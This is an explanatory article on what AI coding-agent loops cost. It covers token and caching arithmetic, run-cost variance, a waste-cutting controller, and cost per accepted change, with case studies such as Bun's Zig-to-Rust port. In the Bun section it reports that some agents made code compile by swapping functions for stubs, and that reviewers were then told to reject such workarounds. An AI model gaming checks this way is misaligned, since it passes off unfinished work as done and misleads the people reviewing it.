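The developer with the nightly dependency loop can't choose a sensible spending cap until she knows what an ordinary run costs. Most of that cost is usually for input, because the provider charges for the whole conversation every time the harness resends it.

### One long session or ten short ones

In this calculation, a turn is one request to the model plus the tool results that follow it. Suppose a session starts with C tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and prompt, and each turn adds d tokens of output and tool results. The first request then contains C tokens, the second C + d and the third C + 2d. Over n turns, the total input is

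nC + dn(n − 1)/2.

The second term grows roughly with the square of n, so doubling the length of a session roughly quadruples it. If the developer splits the same n turns into k equal sessions, the total is

nC + dn(n/k − 1)/2.

An agent that runs 200 turns in one session, with a 20,000-token start and 1,000 new tokens per turn, sends 23.9 million tokens, of which 4 million are the repeated start and 19.9 million are the growing conversation. If the same turns are split into ten sessions of 20, the start still accounts for 4 million tokens but the conversation accounts for only 1.9 million, for a total of 5.9 million.

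By this count, ten sessions should cost a quarter as much, but the formula wrongly assumes that each new session can start work immediately and that every input token costs the same.

### What prompt caching does to the comparison

With prompt caching, the provider stores text it has already processed and charges much less to reuse it when a later request begins with the same text. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists ordinary input to Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million tokens as of 1 December 2026. Storing input for five minutes costs $5 per million tokens, and reading it back costs $0.20 per million. Output costs $20 per million.

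Nearly everything in an agent's request repeats the previous request, so each token is charged once for storage and then at the low price each time it is read again. The long session stores 219,000 tokens for $1.10 and reads 23.7 million for $4.74. If a quarter of the new tokens in each turn are output, the output adds $1, for a total of $6.83. The ten short sessions store more tokens, 390,000, because each session starts from nothing, but they read only 5.5 million, for a total of $4.05. Without caching, the long session would have cost $96.60 and the ten short ones $24.60.

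Rediscovery adds a further cost. Each of the nine later sessions has to read the plan, the specifications and some of the code before it can do useful work, and that text stays in the conversation for all 20 turns. With Opus 5.5, the harness stores the text once and reads it back 19 times, which together cost $8.80 per million tokens. The last column of the table shows how much each later session could load at the start before ten sessions cost as much as one. The GPT-6 Astra row uses the prices OpenAI published in September 2026.

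| Model | One session | Ten sessions | Rereading that cancels the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, no caching | $96.60 | $24.60 | 100,000 tokens |
| GPT-6 Astra | $28.92 | $12.89 | 57,000 tokens |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $6.83 | $4.05 | 35,000 tokens |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.93 | $7.00 | 15,000 tokens |

If every later session loads 50,000 tokens, ten sessions with Opus 5.5 cost $8.01, more than the single session, even though they use 14.9 million input tokens instead of 23.9 million. Splitting the work stops saving money sooner when a model's cached input is cheaper relative to its ordinary input. Cached input costs a tenth as much as ordinary input for Astra, a twentieth for Opus 5.5 and a fortieth for Fable 5.2. The table doesn't show which vendor is cheaper, because different models need different numbers of turns and tokens for the same work.

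A loop like Huntley's, which rereads its specifications in every run, could easily pass 35,000 tokens on a large project. But at these prices the difference is a few dollars, which may matter less than any improvement in quality from a fresh context.

### When the cache doesn't help

The five-minute cache can expire while the agent waits for a test. If a ten-minute suite runs halfway through the long session, the harness must store about 119,000 tokens again, which costs about $0.57 more than reading them from the cache. The same delay in one of the short sessions adds at most $0.18. Anthropic sells a one-hour cache at $8 per million tokens stored. Using it would add $0.66 to the long session, so it would save money if the session had two or more such delays.

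If an earlier part of the conversation changes, later requests can reuse the cached text only up to the first change. A harness that shortens old tool output to save tokens may therefore have to cache everything after that output again.

Extra agents also add storage charges. The blogger akulakov points out in *Token Savings in Practice* that each subagent stores the shared context again, which costs 10 to 20 times as much as reading it. At current Opus 5.5 prices, storing it costs 25 times as much.

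Some models also cost more per token when requests are long. Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's cheapest current model, costs five times as much per token when a request exceeds 100,000 tokens. The long session in the example passes that point at its 82nd turn and costs about $1.17 with Haiku, compared with $0.13 for the ten short sessions, excluding rereading. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, input and cache prices double for requests over 272,000 tokens. Anthropic's larger current models have no surcharge for long requests.

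### Fewer tokens and a higher bill

*Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (2026) tested tools that shorten what an agent reads, using 2,848 paired runs and the amounts the provider actually billed. The tools removed an estimated 38% of the raw tool output, but costs rose by 6.8%. Storing and reading cached text made up about 80% of the bill, compared with 85% for one session and 75% for ten in the example with Opus 5.5.

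The agents had needed extra turns to diagnose problems, run tests and fetch text again. Vaughan (2026), in a post also titled *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, explains one way this happened. Some coding agents edit a file by quoting the exact text they want to replace. When a compression tool had altered that text, the edit failed, and the agent read more files to find out why. Compressed search results also broke commands that expected the usual format.

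GitHub's *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality* makes the same point about short tool responses, which can force an agent to make more calls to get the missing information.

Vaughan (2026), in *The 76 Per Cent Problem*, cites research in which file reads, searches and terminal output took up 67% to 76% of an agent's tokens, and he concludes that this spending brings almost no benefit. Much of it probably is unnecessary, but an agent can't safely change code it hasn't read. The whole bill and the number of finished tasks are a better test of a compression tool than its own count of saved tokens, which leaves out the extra turns the agent takes.

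### The same task can cost twice as much

A second run of the same task may cost far more than the first, even if the set-up hasn't changed. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, had eight models attempt each of the 500 tasks in SWE-Bench Verified four times. On average, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest. In the most extreme cases, one run used 30 times as many tokens as another run of the same task.

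Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest, then levelled off as costs rose further. In the expensive runs, agents repeatedly opened and edited the same files.

Neither experts' time estimates nor the agents' own forecasts predicted token use well. About 7% of the tasks that experts expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. The correlation between the agents' forecasts and their actual use never exceeded 0.39, and every model underestimated how many tokens it would use. Newer models have since overtaken the ones in this study, so the exact figures may have changed.

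Measuring several trial runs is safer than asking the agent to estimate the cost. A whole loop is easier to budget for than a single run, because cheap and expensive runs partly cancel out. If the cost of a run typically varies by a third around its average, the total for thirty independent runs varies by only about 6%. But runs in one project can get stuck on the same problem, which can make the total much higher than expected.

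### A small model can use more tokens than a large one

VS Code's *What 50,000 Runs of a 5-Line Eval Taught Us* (2026) shows why choosing a model with a lower price per token may not cut the bill. Before every set of tests, the team that evaluates VS Code's agent gives it the instruction "Add HELLO to HELLO.txt" in an empty folder. Over six months this produced 50,974 runs with 30 models.

The direct solution is a single tool call of about 50 output tokens. One model used it in every successful run, while five never did. Some models first wrote a plan or searched a folder that the prompt had already described as empty. Average output per model ranged from 55 tokens to 3,676, with the highest average coming from a "mini" model.

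Within one model family, the larger model averaged 160 output tokens and a smaller one 485. The smaller model's output would be cheaper on this task only if it cost less than a third as much per token. Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs half as much per token as Opus 5.5, so it would be more expensive with those token counts. Haiku 5.5 costs a fortieth as much and would still be far cheaper. VS Code doesn't name the tested models, so their costs can't be calculated.

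The team warns against drawing broad conclusions from a one-step task. Planning that is wasteful when writing a five-letter file may prevent a serious mistake in a long job. But Bai and colleagues found large differences in token use on real bugs too. Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5 on the same tasks. The models ranked in much the same order by token use on the tasks that all of them solved.

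Reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers, can also affect the cost of a run. OpenAI charges the same price per token at every setting, but higher effort can use more tokens.

### What Microsoft's controller saved

*TokenEconomizer*, whose stall detector was described earlier, is a controller that Microsoft Research built with colleagues at UC Berkeley and Microsoft Security. It runs outside the agent and changes only the agent's instructions, its list of tools and when the agent stops.

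The researchers first looked for waste in 60 ordinary runs of Claude Code with Opus 4.8, ten in each of six projects. They found three main kinds:

- Agents kept rediscovering how a project works. Once at least five tasks had gone before, 30% of an agent's tool calls repeated an action from an earlier task in the same project. Compared with the history of another project, the figure was 7%.
- Every request carried descriptions of 23 tools. The agents never called 16 of them, and three tools accounted for 98% of all calls.
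- The ten failed tasks were 17% of the total but took 32% of the money. A failed task therefore cost about 2.4 times as much as a successful one.

The controller adds short facts to the agent's instructions, such as which test command works. A model proposes each fact, and the controller uses it only after three tasks that changed different files have confirmed it. If later runs contradict the fact, the controller drops it. The controller also removes tools that have gone unused for three tasks or that a model judges irrelevant, and restores the full list every fifth task in case a removal was a mistake. When an agent seems stuck, the controller first suggests a different approach and stops the run only if the agent still seems stuck.

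The main test used 277 tasks from the same six projects and five combinations of agent and model. Including its own model calls, the controller cut the average cost by 18.4% to 30.9%. The share of solved tasks rose in four combinations and fell by one percentage point in the fifth. The researchers also measured each part separately with Claude Code, and compared the result with simply lowering the reasoning effort:

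| Change | Cost reduction | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Medium effort instead of high | 17% to 29% | 1.8 to 4.7 points lower |
| Low effort instead of high | 31% to 46% | 3.6 to 10.3 points lower |
| Fewer tools | 13% to 18% | About half a point lower |
| Short facts about the project | 12% to 14% | 0.2 to 2.6 points higher |
| Stopping stuck runs | 5% to 7% | 1.4 points lower to 1.5 higher |

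Differences of about a point could be chance. How much the larger drops matter depends on what happens after a failure. With Sonnet 5 in Claude Code, low effort still reduced the cost per solved task by about 37%. In a loop, though, an unnoticed failure makes the next run more likely to fail, and the benchmark doesn't measure that effect.

The savings may not carry over fully to a real loop. Each of the 277 tasks started from a clean copy of the project, so no agent had to build on another's work. The researchers had also tuned the controller on these six projects, and it learned to recognize a successful run from the benchmark's own grader, which an overnight loop doesn't have. A second benchmark was closer to a loop because each task built on the last, and there the savings were 16.0% to 21.2%. That is still a worthwhile reduction, although the people who reported it also built the controller.

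A developer can get some of the benefit by hand. Huntley's `AGENT.md` already holds the facts about building and testing, and switching off unused tools takes a few minutes. The file and the tool selection both need an occasional check, because a stale fact or a missing tool can cost more than it saves.

### A night spent waiting

Token bills don't measure how long runs take. Juraj Blahunka had Claude Code agents build features overnight for his iPhone note-taking app. In *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting* (2026), he reports that they finished 11 features one after another in 14.6 hours, and that the model was active for only 26% of that time.

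| Activity | Minutes | Share of the night |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that operate the app's screens | 292 | 33% |
| Checks and video recordings in the phone simulator | 287 | 33% |
| The model thinking and writing | 227 | 26% |
| Waiting for code review | 47 | 5% |
| Unit tests, builds and coordination | 30 | 3% |

A model twice as fast would have shortened the overnight run by only about 13%. The 47 runs of the unit tests took a total of 13 minutes, while a single run of the full screen tests took between 6 and 15 minutes. A five-minute cache would expire before one of those longer runs finished.

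Reviews were quick, but acting on them took 289 minutes because each repair required more time in the simulator. The two reviewing models found 127 problems, of which about 36 were real bugs. Another 56 were minor style issues, and each set off its own round of repairs and tests. Blahunka now saves style issues for one final pass.

His biggest change was to build two features at once, each with its own copy of the code and its own simulator. He says the next run produced twice as many features. Earlier, when he split the tests across three simulators, they finished in 274 seconds instead of 375, but one test failed because of the extra load. A loop that treated such a failure as a bug would send an agent to repair working code.

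These figures come from one night on one app, and an AI agent sorted the minutes into categories, with an expected error of about 10%. Phone simulators are slow, so an agent working on a date library would spend far less time waiting. Blahunka could have built more before morning without the waiting, but the waiting itself costs little money. Anthropic charges $0.08 an hour to run its hosted agents, on top of tokens, so the hourly fee for a night this long would come to under $1.20.

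### Limits on spending and what they risk

A cap per run limits the cost of one stuck agent. Developers can base it on how long successful runs take. TokenEconomizer sets a threshold 25% above the number of turns within which 90% of a project's successful runs finished. It treats longer runs as suspicious but doesn't stop them automatically. A hard cap at that threshold would occasionally end a run that was about to succeed, wasting the money already spent on it. A cap also works better in some projects than in others. In Matplotlib, a plotting library, failed runs averaged 45 turns and successful ones 20. In Sphinx, a documentation tool, the averages were 36 and 31, so no cap could have separated them well.

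Limiting the spending per run and the number of runs caps a loop's total cost. If each run may spend $1 and the loop may start thirty runs, the bill can't exceed $30, provided the spending limit counts everything a run starts. Tech Trenches' *The Slot Machine That Codes* describes a user's bug report in which Claude Code's subagents kept starting further subagents, fifty levels deep, and used four million tokens in under five minutes. Email alerts are too slow to stop this, and akulakov notes that alerts from cloud providers can arrive hours late. Tech Trenches also reports that loop enthusiasts advise starting with a limit of ten or twenty iterations.

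Stall detection can end a bad run well before it reaches the cap, but repeated errors alone are a poor signal. In Microsoft's 60 runs, 36 of the 50 successful ones also hit the same error more than once, and more than half of the money spent after a first repetition went to runs that eventually succeeded. Stopping every agent at its second identical error would have ended most of the successful runs. This may explain why the more careful detector saved only 5% to 7%.

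Cheaper models suit steps with an obvious right answer. Anthropic recommends Haiku for simple tasks, Sonnet for most production work and Opus for the most complex reasoning. In the dependency loop, Haiku could pick the outdated library and summarise its release notes, while a stronger model repairs the code. But if Haiku's summary leaves out a change in how the payment library rounds refunds, the stronger model may repair the code without accounting for it, and the run can still look successful. It makes sense to switch models between runs, when the new session has to load its context anyway. For chores such as formatting files or extracting log data, Google Cloud suggests having the agent write a small script, which can then repeat the job without the model.

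Narrower tests would also have shortened Blahunka's overnight run. His agents now run only the tests that a change affects, and run the full set once per feature, after the last commit. In *What I Learned After Burning 3.3B Tokens on a Long Refactor*, the developer baarse similarly advises making several related edits before an expensive check. If one of those edits breaks something elsewhere, the agent finds out later and has more changes to search through.

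## When repeated runs pay for themselves

Cost per accepted change is a better measure than the bill. It is the total spent on runs and reviews divided by the number of changes that people merge. A $200 run can be a bargain if it saves a week of work, but even $2 is wasted on a run whose result nobody merges.

### From a $10 run to a $100 change

Suppose each run costs c and produces one candidate change, a person's time to review it costs r, and a share p of the candidates is good enough to merge. If attempts are independent, it takes 1/p of them on average to get one accepted change, which therefore costs

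(c + r)/p.

With c = $10, r = $40 (half an hour at $80 an hour) and p = 0.5, the total is $100, of which $20 pays for the model and $80 for the reviewer.

Suppose an automatic check costs $1 per candidate, passes every good candidate and stops 80% of the bad ones. Out of 100 candidates, 50 good ones and 10 bad ones then reach the reviewer. The runs cost $1,000, the checks $100 and the reviews $2,400, so the 50 accepted changes cost $70 each. The check therefore saves more than a free model would, since accepted changes would cost $80 each with a free model and no check.

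Researchers call the model's part of the cost, c/p, the cost-of-pass, a measure that *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) credits to Erol and colleagues. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) reports it for four agent set-ups on 300 tasks. The most accurate set-up solved 76.7% of the tasks and cost 52 cents per task attempted, or 68 cents per task solved. The least accurate solved 65.7% and cost 10 cents per task attempted, or 16 cents per task solved.

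By that measure the weaker set-up is four times cheaper. But if a person has to review every candidate, its extra failures make it the more expensive option once each review costs more than about $2.40, or two minutes of a developer's time. Harder tasks raise the review cost per solved task. Agents in *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) solved 31.5% of tasks at an average of $1.59 per attempt, or about $5 per solved task. Reviewing every candidate at $40 each would raise that to $132.

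Good feedback can make a cheaper model the better choice. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), agents tried to repair rule violations in pull requests with and without findings from an external checker. With the findings, Claude Sonnet 5.5 repaired the violations in 90% of runs at 17 cents per change, or about 19 cents per successful repair. Without them, Claude Fable 5.1 cost 91 cents per change, so it would have been more expensive even if every run had succeeded. These were small repairs with a clear rule to satisfy, and the result may not hold for new features.

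A fuller specification can also lower c. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) cut specifications down to just a user story, a sentence or so about what a user wants. Costs rose by about 30%, with no clear change in the share of tasks solved. The study covered only five tasks, and the increase ranged from 13% on one to 115% on another.

### Bad changes that get merged

The example so far assumes the reviewer never merges a bad change. Suppose she misses one bad candidate in ten, and each mistake costs $1,000 to find and repair later. Without the automatic check, 50 bad candidates reach her and she merges five. The total for 100 candidates doubles from $5,000 to $10,000, or $200 for each good change. With the check, only ten bad candidates reach her and she merges one, so the total is $4,500, or $90 for each good change.

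The second figure assumes that the check and the reviewer miss different things. If the ten bad candidates that pass the check include all five that she would have missed without the check, the cost is $170 for each good change. This is a realistic risk when the tests and the reviewer rely on the same faulty specification. In software that handles payments, one mistake might cost $100,000, which would far outweigh a few dollars saved on runs.

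### Why the second attempt is worth less than the first

Dividing by p also assumes that a failed attempt doesn't change the chance that the next one will succeed. Suppose half the tasks on a list are easy, with a 90% chance of success per attempt, and the other half are hard, with a 10% chance. The average is still 50%. But a task that has failed once is probably hard, so the chance that a second attempt succeeds is only 18%. Retrying every task until it succeeds will cost $278 per accepted change instead of $100.

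Some tasks will fail no matter how many times the agent runs. Huntley's contradictory keyword would have made every run fail, and so would a missing permission. Later runs may also start from code that an earlier run damaged.

Another attempt is worth making if p × V is greater than c + r, where p is the chance that the attempt succeeds, V is the value of the finished change, c is the cost of the run and r is the cost of review. If a change is worth $200 and an attempt costs $50 including review, p must be above 25%. The first attempt at an unknown task easily exceeds that threshold, but the second doesn't unless something has changed. Telling the agent which tests failed helps, as it did in BOBA-Bench. A loop that can't supply new information after a failure should usually move on to another task.

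### Four reported bills

Advocates of loops tend to quote the bills of a few famous projects. The formula shows what those bills leave out.

| Project | Reported model bill | Main check | Who judged the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huntley's language CURSED, three versions | About $14,000 | Compilers and tests | Huntley |
| A contract that Huntley mentions | $297 | Not reported | Not reported |
| OpenClaw, 30 days with about 100 agents | $1.3 million | Reviews by agents, security tools and benchmarks | The team that ran the agents |
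| Bun's move from Zig to Rust | About $165,000 | Existing tests with over a million assertions | Its lead developer, then its users |

Willison (2025) quotes Huntley's estimate that CURSED cost $14,000. The agents first wrote it in C and then ported it to Rust and Zig, so Huntley divides by three and gets about $5,000 per compiler. In *i ran Claude in a loop for three months*, Huntley reports that CURSED can produce working programs for macOS, Linux and Windows. Its editor extensions are half finished, and many of its standard library packages are incomplete.

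The $14,000 doesn't include the time Huntley spent watching the output and adjusting the prompts. Ten hours a week at $100 an hour would have added $13,000 over the three months, nearly doubling the cost. The result is also hard to value because Huntley's stated measure of success is for CURSED to appear as the most loved or most hated language in a developer survey. That goal is fine for a hobby, but another buyer couldn't put a price on it.

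The $297 figure is weaker evidence. Huntley writes that an engineer he taught used the technique on a contract and got "the wildest ROI" (return on investment), but he gives no figures. Someone else's notes on his post put the contract at $50,000 and the AI costs at $297. Even if both numbers are right, they aren't comparable, because a contract price covers the contractor's hours, the risk of having to redo the work and a profit, while the $297 covers only the model. Nobody can calculate a cost per accepted change without knowing the hours worked and the client's assessment of the software.

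Peter Steinberger's bill is much better documented. He founded the open-source project OpenClaw and joined OpenAI in February 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burned through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens*, his dashboard showed $1,305,088.81 over 30 days for 603 billion tokens and 7.6 million requests, and OpenAI covers the cost. Tech Trenches reports that the bill would have been around $300,000 with Codex's Fast Mode off, so Fast Mode accounted for about $1 million of it.

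Peter Steinberger's team of about three people used roughly 100 Codex instances to review pull requests, search commits for security holes, merge duplicate bug reports and write fixes, according to The Decoder's *For $1.3 million a month, OpenClaw founder Peter Steinberger runs 100 AI agents*. Some agents listen in on meetings and start work on features that the team discusses. At about $1.3 million for the month, each accepted change cost $261 if there were 5,000 of them, or $26 if there were 50,000. Much of the work was reviewing and sorting, which may be useful without producing any change. The bill alone isn't enough to judge whether a company paying for its own agents should copy this setup.

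### Moving Bun to Rust

The strongest case is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser. Bun had memory leaks and crashes, many of them caused by code that Rust's compiler would have rejected. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, describes using Claude to translate its 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

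Sumner began by discussing with Claude for about three hours how to translate Zig's patterns, then tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. Up to 64 agents worked at once. Two reviewing agents, told to find fault with each change, checked it, and another agent applied the corrections. When a problem recurred, Sumner had the loop changed instead of fixing the code by hand. For example, some agents got the code to compile by replacing functions with stubs, so he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it.

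Unlike most loops, the project had an old program that already defined what the new one should do, and tests that could run unchanged against the Rust version because they were written in TypeScript. Sumner says the agents didn't skip or delete any of the tests.

The tests still missed 19 known regressions, all since fixed. In one, an agent left a placeholder value of 64 where the original used up to 2,048. This cut the number of long file names that Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the lower limit. The new version also fixes 128 bugs, by Sumner's count. In one test that built the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6.7 gigabytes to about 0.6. Claude Code has used the Rust version since June, and Prisma, an outside company, reported that the new version fixed problems the company had encountered with the old one.

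Three engineers at $250,000 a year each would have cost $750,000, against $165,000 for the model. Sumner's 11 days would add about $11,000, and the later security reviews and clean-up would add more. But he also says that the team would never have spent a year on the rewrite and that the realistic alternative was to do nothing, so the $585,000 difference isn't a saving. The port paid for itself if a more stable Bun is worth more than the port cost. That seems plausible for a tool with over 22 million downloads a month, but it is harder to calculate.

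Sumner has an interest in the outcome because Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025. He also used a pre-release version of Fable 5. Willison (2026) points out that Anthropic's employees don't pay for their tokens, so nobody on the team had to decide in advance whether an uncertain experiment was worth $165,000.

The outcome of Bun's Rust rewrite was very uncertain. A comment in the Hacker News thread *Bun's experimental Rust rewrite hits 99.8% test compatibility on Linux x64 glibc* quotes a Bun developer's remark from four days earlier that there was "a very high chance all this code gets thrown out completely". If it had been thrown out, the project would probably not be a famous example of what loops can do. If one in four such attempts succeeded and every attempt cost $165,000, each success would cost $660,000. Failed attempts would probably end sooner and cost less, but people seldom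 publish what they spent on them.

### Much more code, a few more releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) avoids some of this selection. It combines public data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers with records of their AI use, and matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI.

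AI coding tools can be divided into three kinds: tools that complete a line of code, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone until a task is done. Developers who had adopted all three made 2.8 times as many commits and opened 2.5 times as many pull requests as they would have otherwise. The number of lines of code was 17.3 times as high, but the number of releases was only 1.3 times as high. A release is a version that developers package for others to use, so it is closer to a delivered product than a commit is.

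The researchers explain the gap by the work that people still do after the code exists, such as reviewing it and deciding what to ship. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for this human work. A simplified version of their model shows how strong the effect is. Let X be the amount of code and H the amount of human work, both starting at 1 and equally important. Output is then

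Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If the code doubles and the human work stays the same, output rises by 21%. With unlimited code, it rises by 26% at most. In the full model, agents can also take over part of the later stages, but the same limit applies at every stage where people remain necessary. The shortage of reviewers that He and colleagues found is consistent with this limit.

Demirer and colleagues also tracked new programs in four online marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't grown in any of the four. The apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them; the data don't show which. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, where a loop's work could be valuable without any public release. It also isn't a randomised experiment,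 although the matched developers had followed similar trends beforehand.

The study measures developers' output but not what they spent on agents. Benchmarks compare spending with passed tests, without showing whether anyone would use the result. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), agents had to clarify a client's incomplete requirements and then build the software. GPT-6 Astra completed more tasks than Fable 5.1 and cost less, averaging $5.39 per task against $11.03. Both models met more than 86% of the individual requirements but completed a smaller share of whole tasks, and a client may well reject a program that lacks one essential feature.

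*What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) tries to connect spending with delivery by simulating a team of people and agents. The paper found no direct scientific evidence on the resources an agent needs to build a feature, so it assumes 100 tool calls and two million input tokens per feature. In one estimate, an agent that works only during office hours could produce 178 features in a sprint, a planning period that usually lasts two weeks. At half an hour per feature, reviewing them would take 89 hours, which is more time than a single full-time reviewer has. A team can use the simulation to think through its own numbers, but it doesn't show what teams actually get for their money.

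### Cheap tokens and other people's budgets

Lower prices reduce only c. In the first example, with the $1 check in place, free runs would lower the cost of an accepted change from $70 to $50, and most of that $50 would be for review. Advocates argue that loops are already very cheap and will get cheaper. Heavybit's *development costs less than minimum wage*, which advertises a talk by Huntley, calls their costs "outrageously cheap". For small tasks this is fair, since even the most accurate set-up in the cost-of-pass study solved a task for less than a dollar.

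The better argument for loops is that they do work nobody would otherwise have done. This applies to Bun and to much smaller jobs. Tech Trenches, which is otherwise scathing about loops, describes a developer whose end-to-end tests sometimes failed for no good reason. He told an agent to stabilise the tests without touching the application's code, and to continue until the whole suite had passed 20 times. Over a weekend, the rate of these failures fell from about 12% to under 2%. Few teams would have someone spend a weekend on this, but every developer on the team benefits afterwards.

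Critics reply that the most enthusiastic advocates don't pay for their tokens. Steinberger works for OpenAI, and Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, works for Anthropic. In *Meet "loop engineering"*, Jacobs quotes Steinberger calling himself "the man with unlimited tokens". In *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents*, Pike cites OpenAI's statement that a failed attempt costs it almost nothing, so its staff can freely try ideas and discard most of them. A company that pays list prices can't afford to discard so many attempts. Pike adds that cloud agents make it easy to start a lot of work at once without noticing that some of it is wasted.

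This is a good reason to distrust their sense of what is affordable, but it doesn't make their results false. An outsider can multiply Sumner's token counts by the list prices and decide whether the port would be worth the money.

Maintenance is harder to settle. Huntley answers the objection that people can't maintain such code by asking why they should have to, since another loop can change it. That works only if p stays high as the code grows and the owner accepts changes to code that nobody understands. In the benchmarks of successive changes, agents often broke older features and left them broken, which gives some reason for doubt. Huntley himself says that fixing CURSED will take skilled operators with compiler experience, not Claude working unattended. Sumner took a safer course by keeping the Rust code close enough to the old Zig for his team to recognise it.

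Critics are also right that a lot of the output goes unused. Dex's loop may have done a good job of reworking the front end, but the team never merged it, so the money spent on it produced no accepted changes.

### When a loop is worth starting

Each part of the calculation depends on something the developer can find out before starting a long loop, or after a few trial runs:

| Term | Favours a loop | Counts against it |
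|---|---|---|
| Cost of a run, c | A clear specification and a quick build | A vague request, slow tests, or many agents that nobody watches |
| Cost of review, r | Small changes in code that the reviewer knows | Large changes, or reviewers who are already behind |
| Chance of acceptance, p | An automatic check and many separate tasks | An undecided design, or colleagues working on the same files |
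| Loss from escaped mistakes | Faults that show up quickly and are easy to undo | Payments, security or customers' private data |
| Value of the result, V | A long-standing nuisance or a feature that users have asked for | Features that nobody has asked for |

An expensive run can be worthwhile if its result is valuable enough. Anthropic's harness with an evaluator cost over 20 times as much as a single agent, but only the harness produced a playable game.

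The formula also leaves out the cost of setting up the loop. Suppose the developer with the nightly dependency upgrades spends two days on the sandbox, the prompt and the checks. At $80 an hour, that costs $1,280. Each run costs $3, she needs ten minutes to review each upgrade, and she merges three out of four. An accepted upgrade then costs about $22, compared with $60 for the 45 minutes she would need to do it by hand. She saves $38 on each one and recovers the setup cost after 34 upgrades, or about 45 nights. If one faulty upgrade to the payment library costs the shop $1,300 in wrong refunds, she will need another 34 upgrades to break even.
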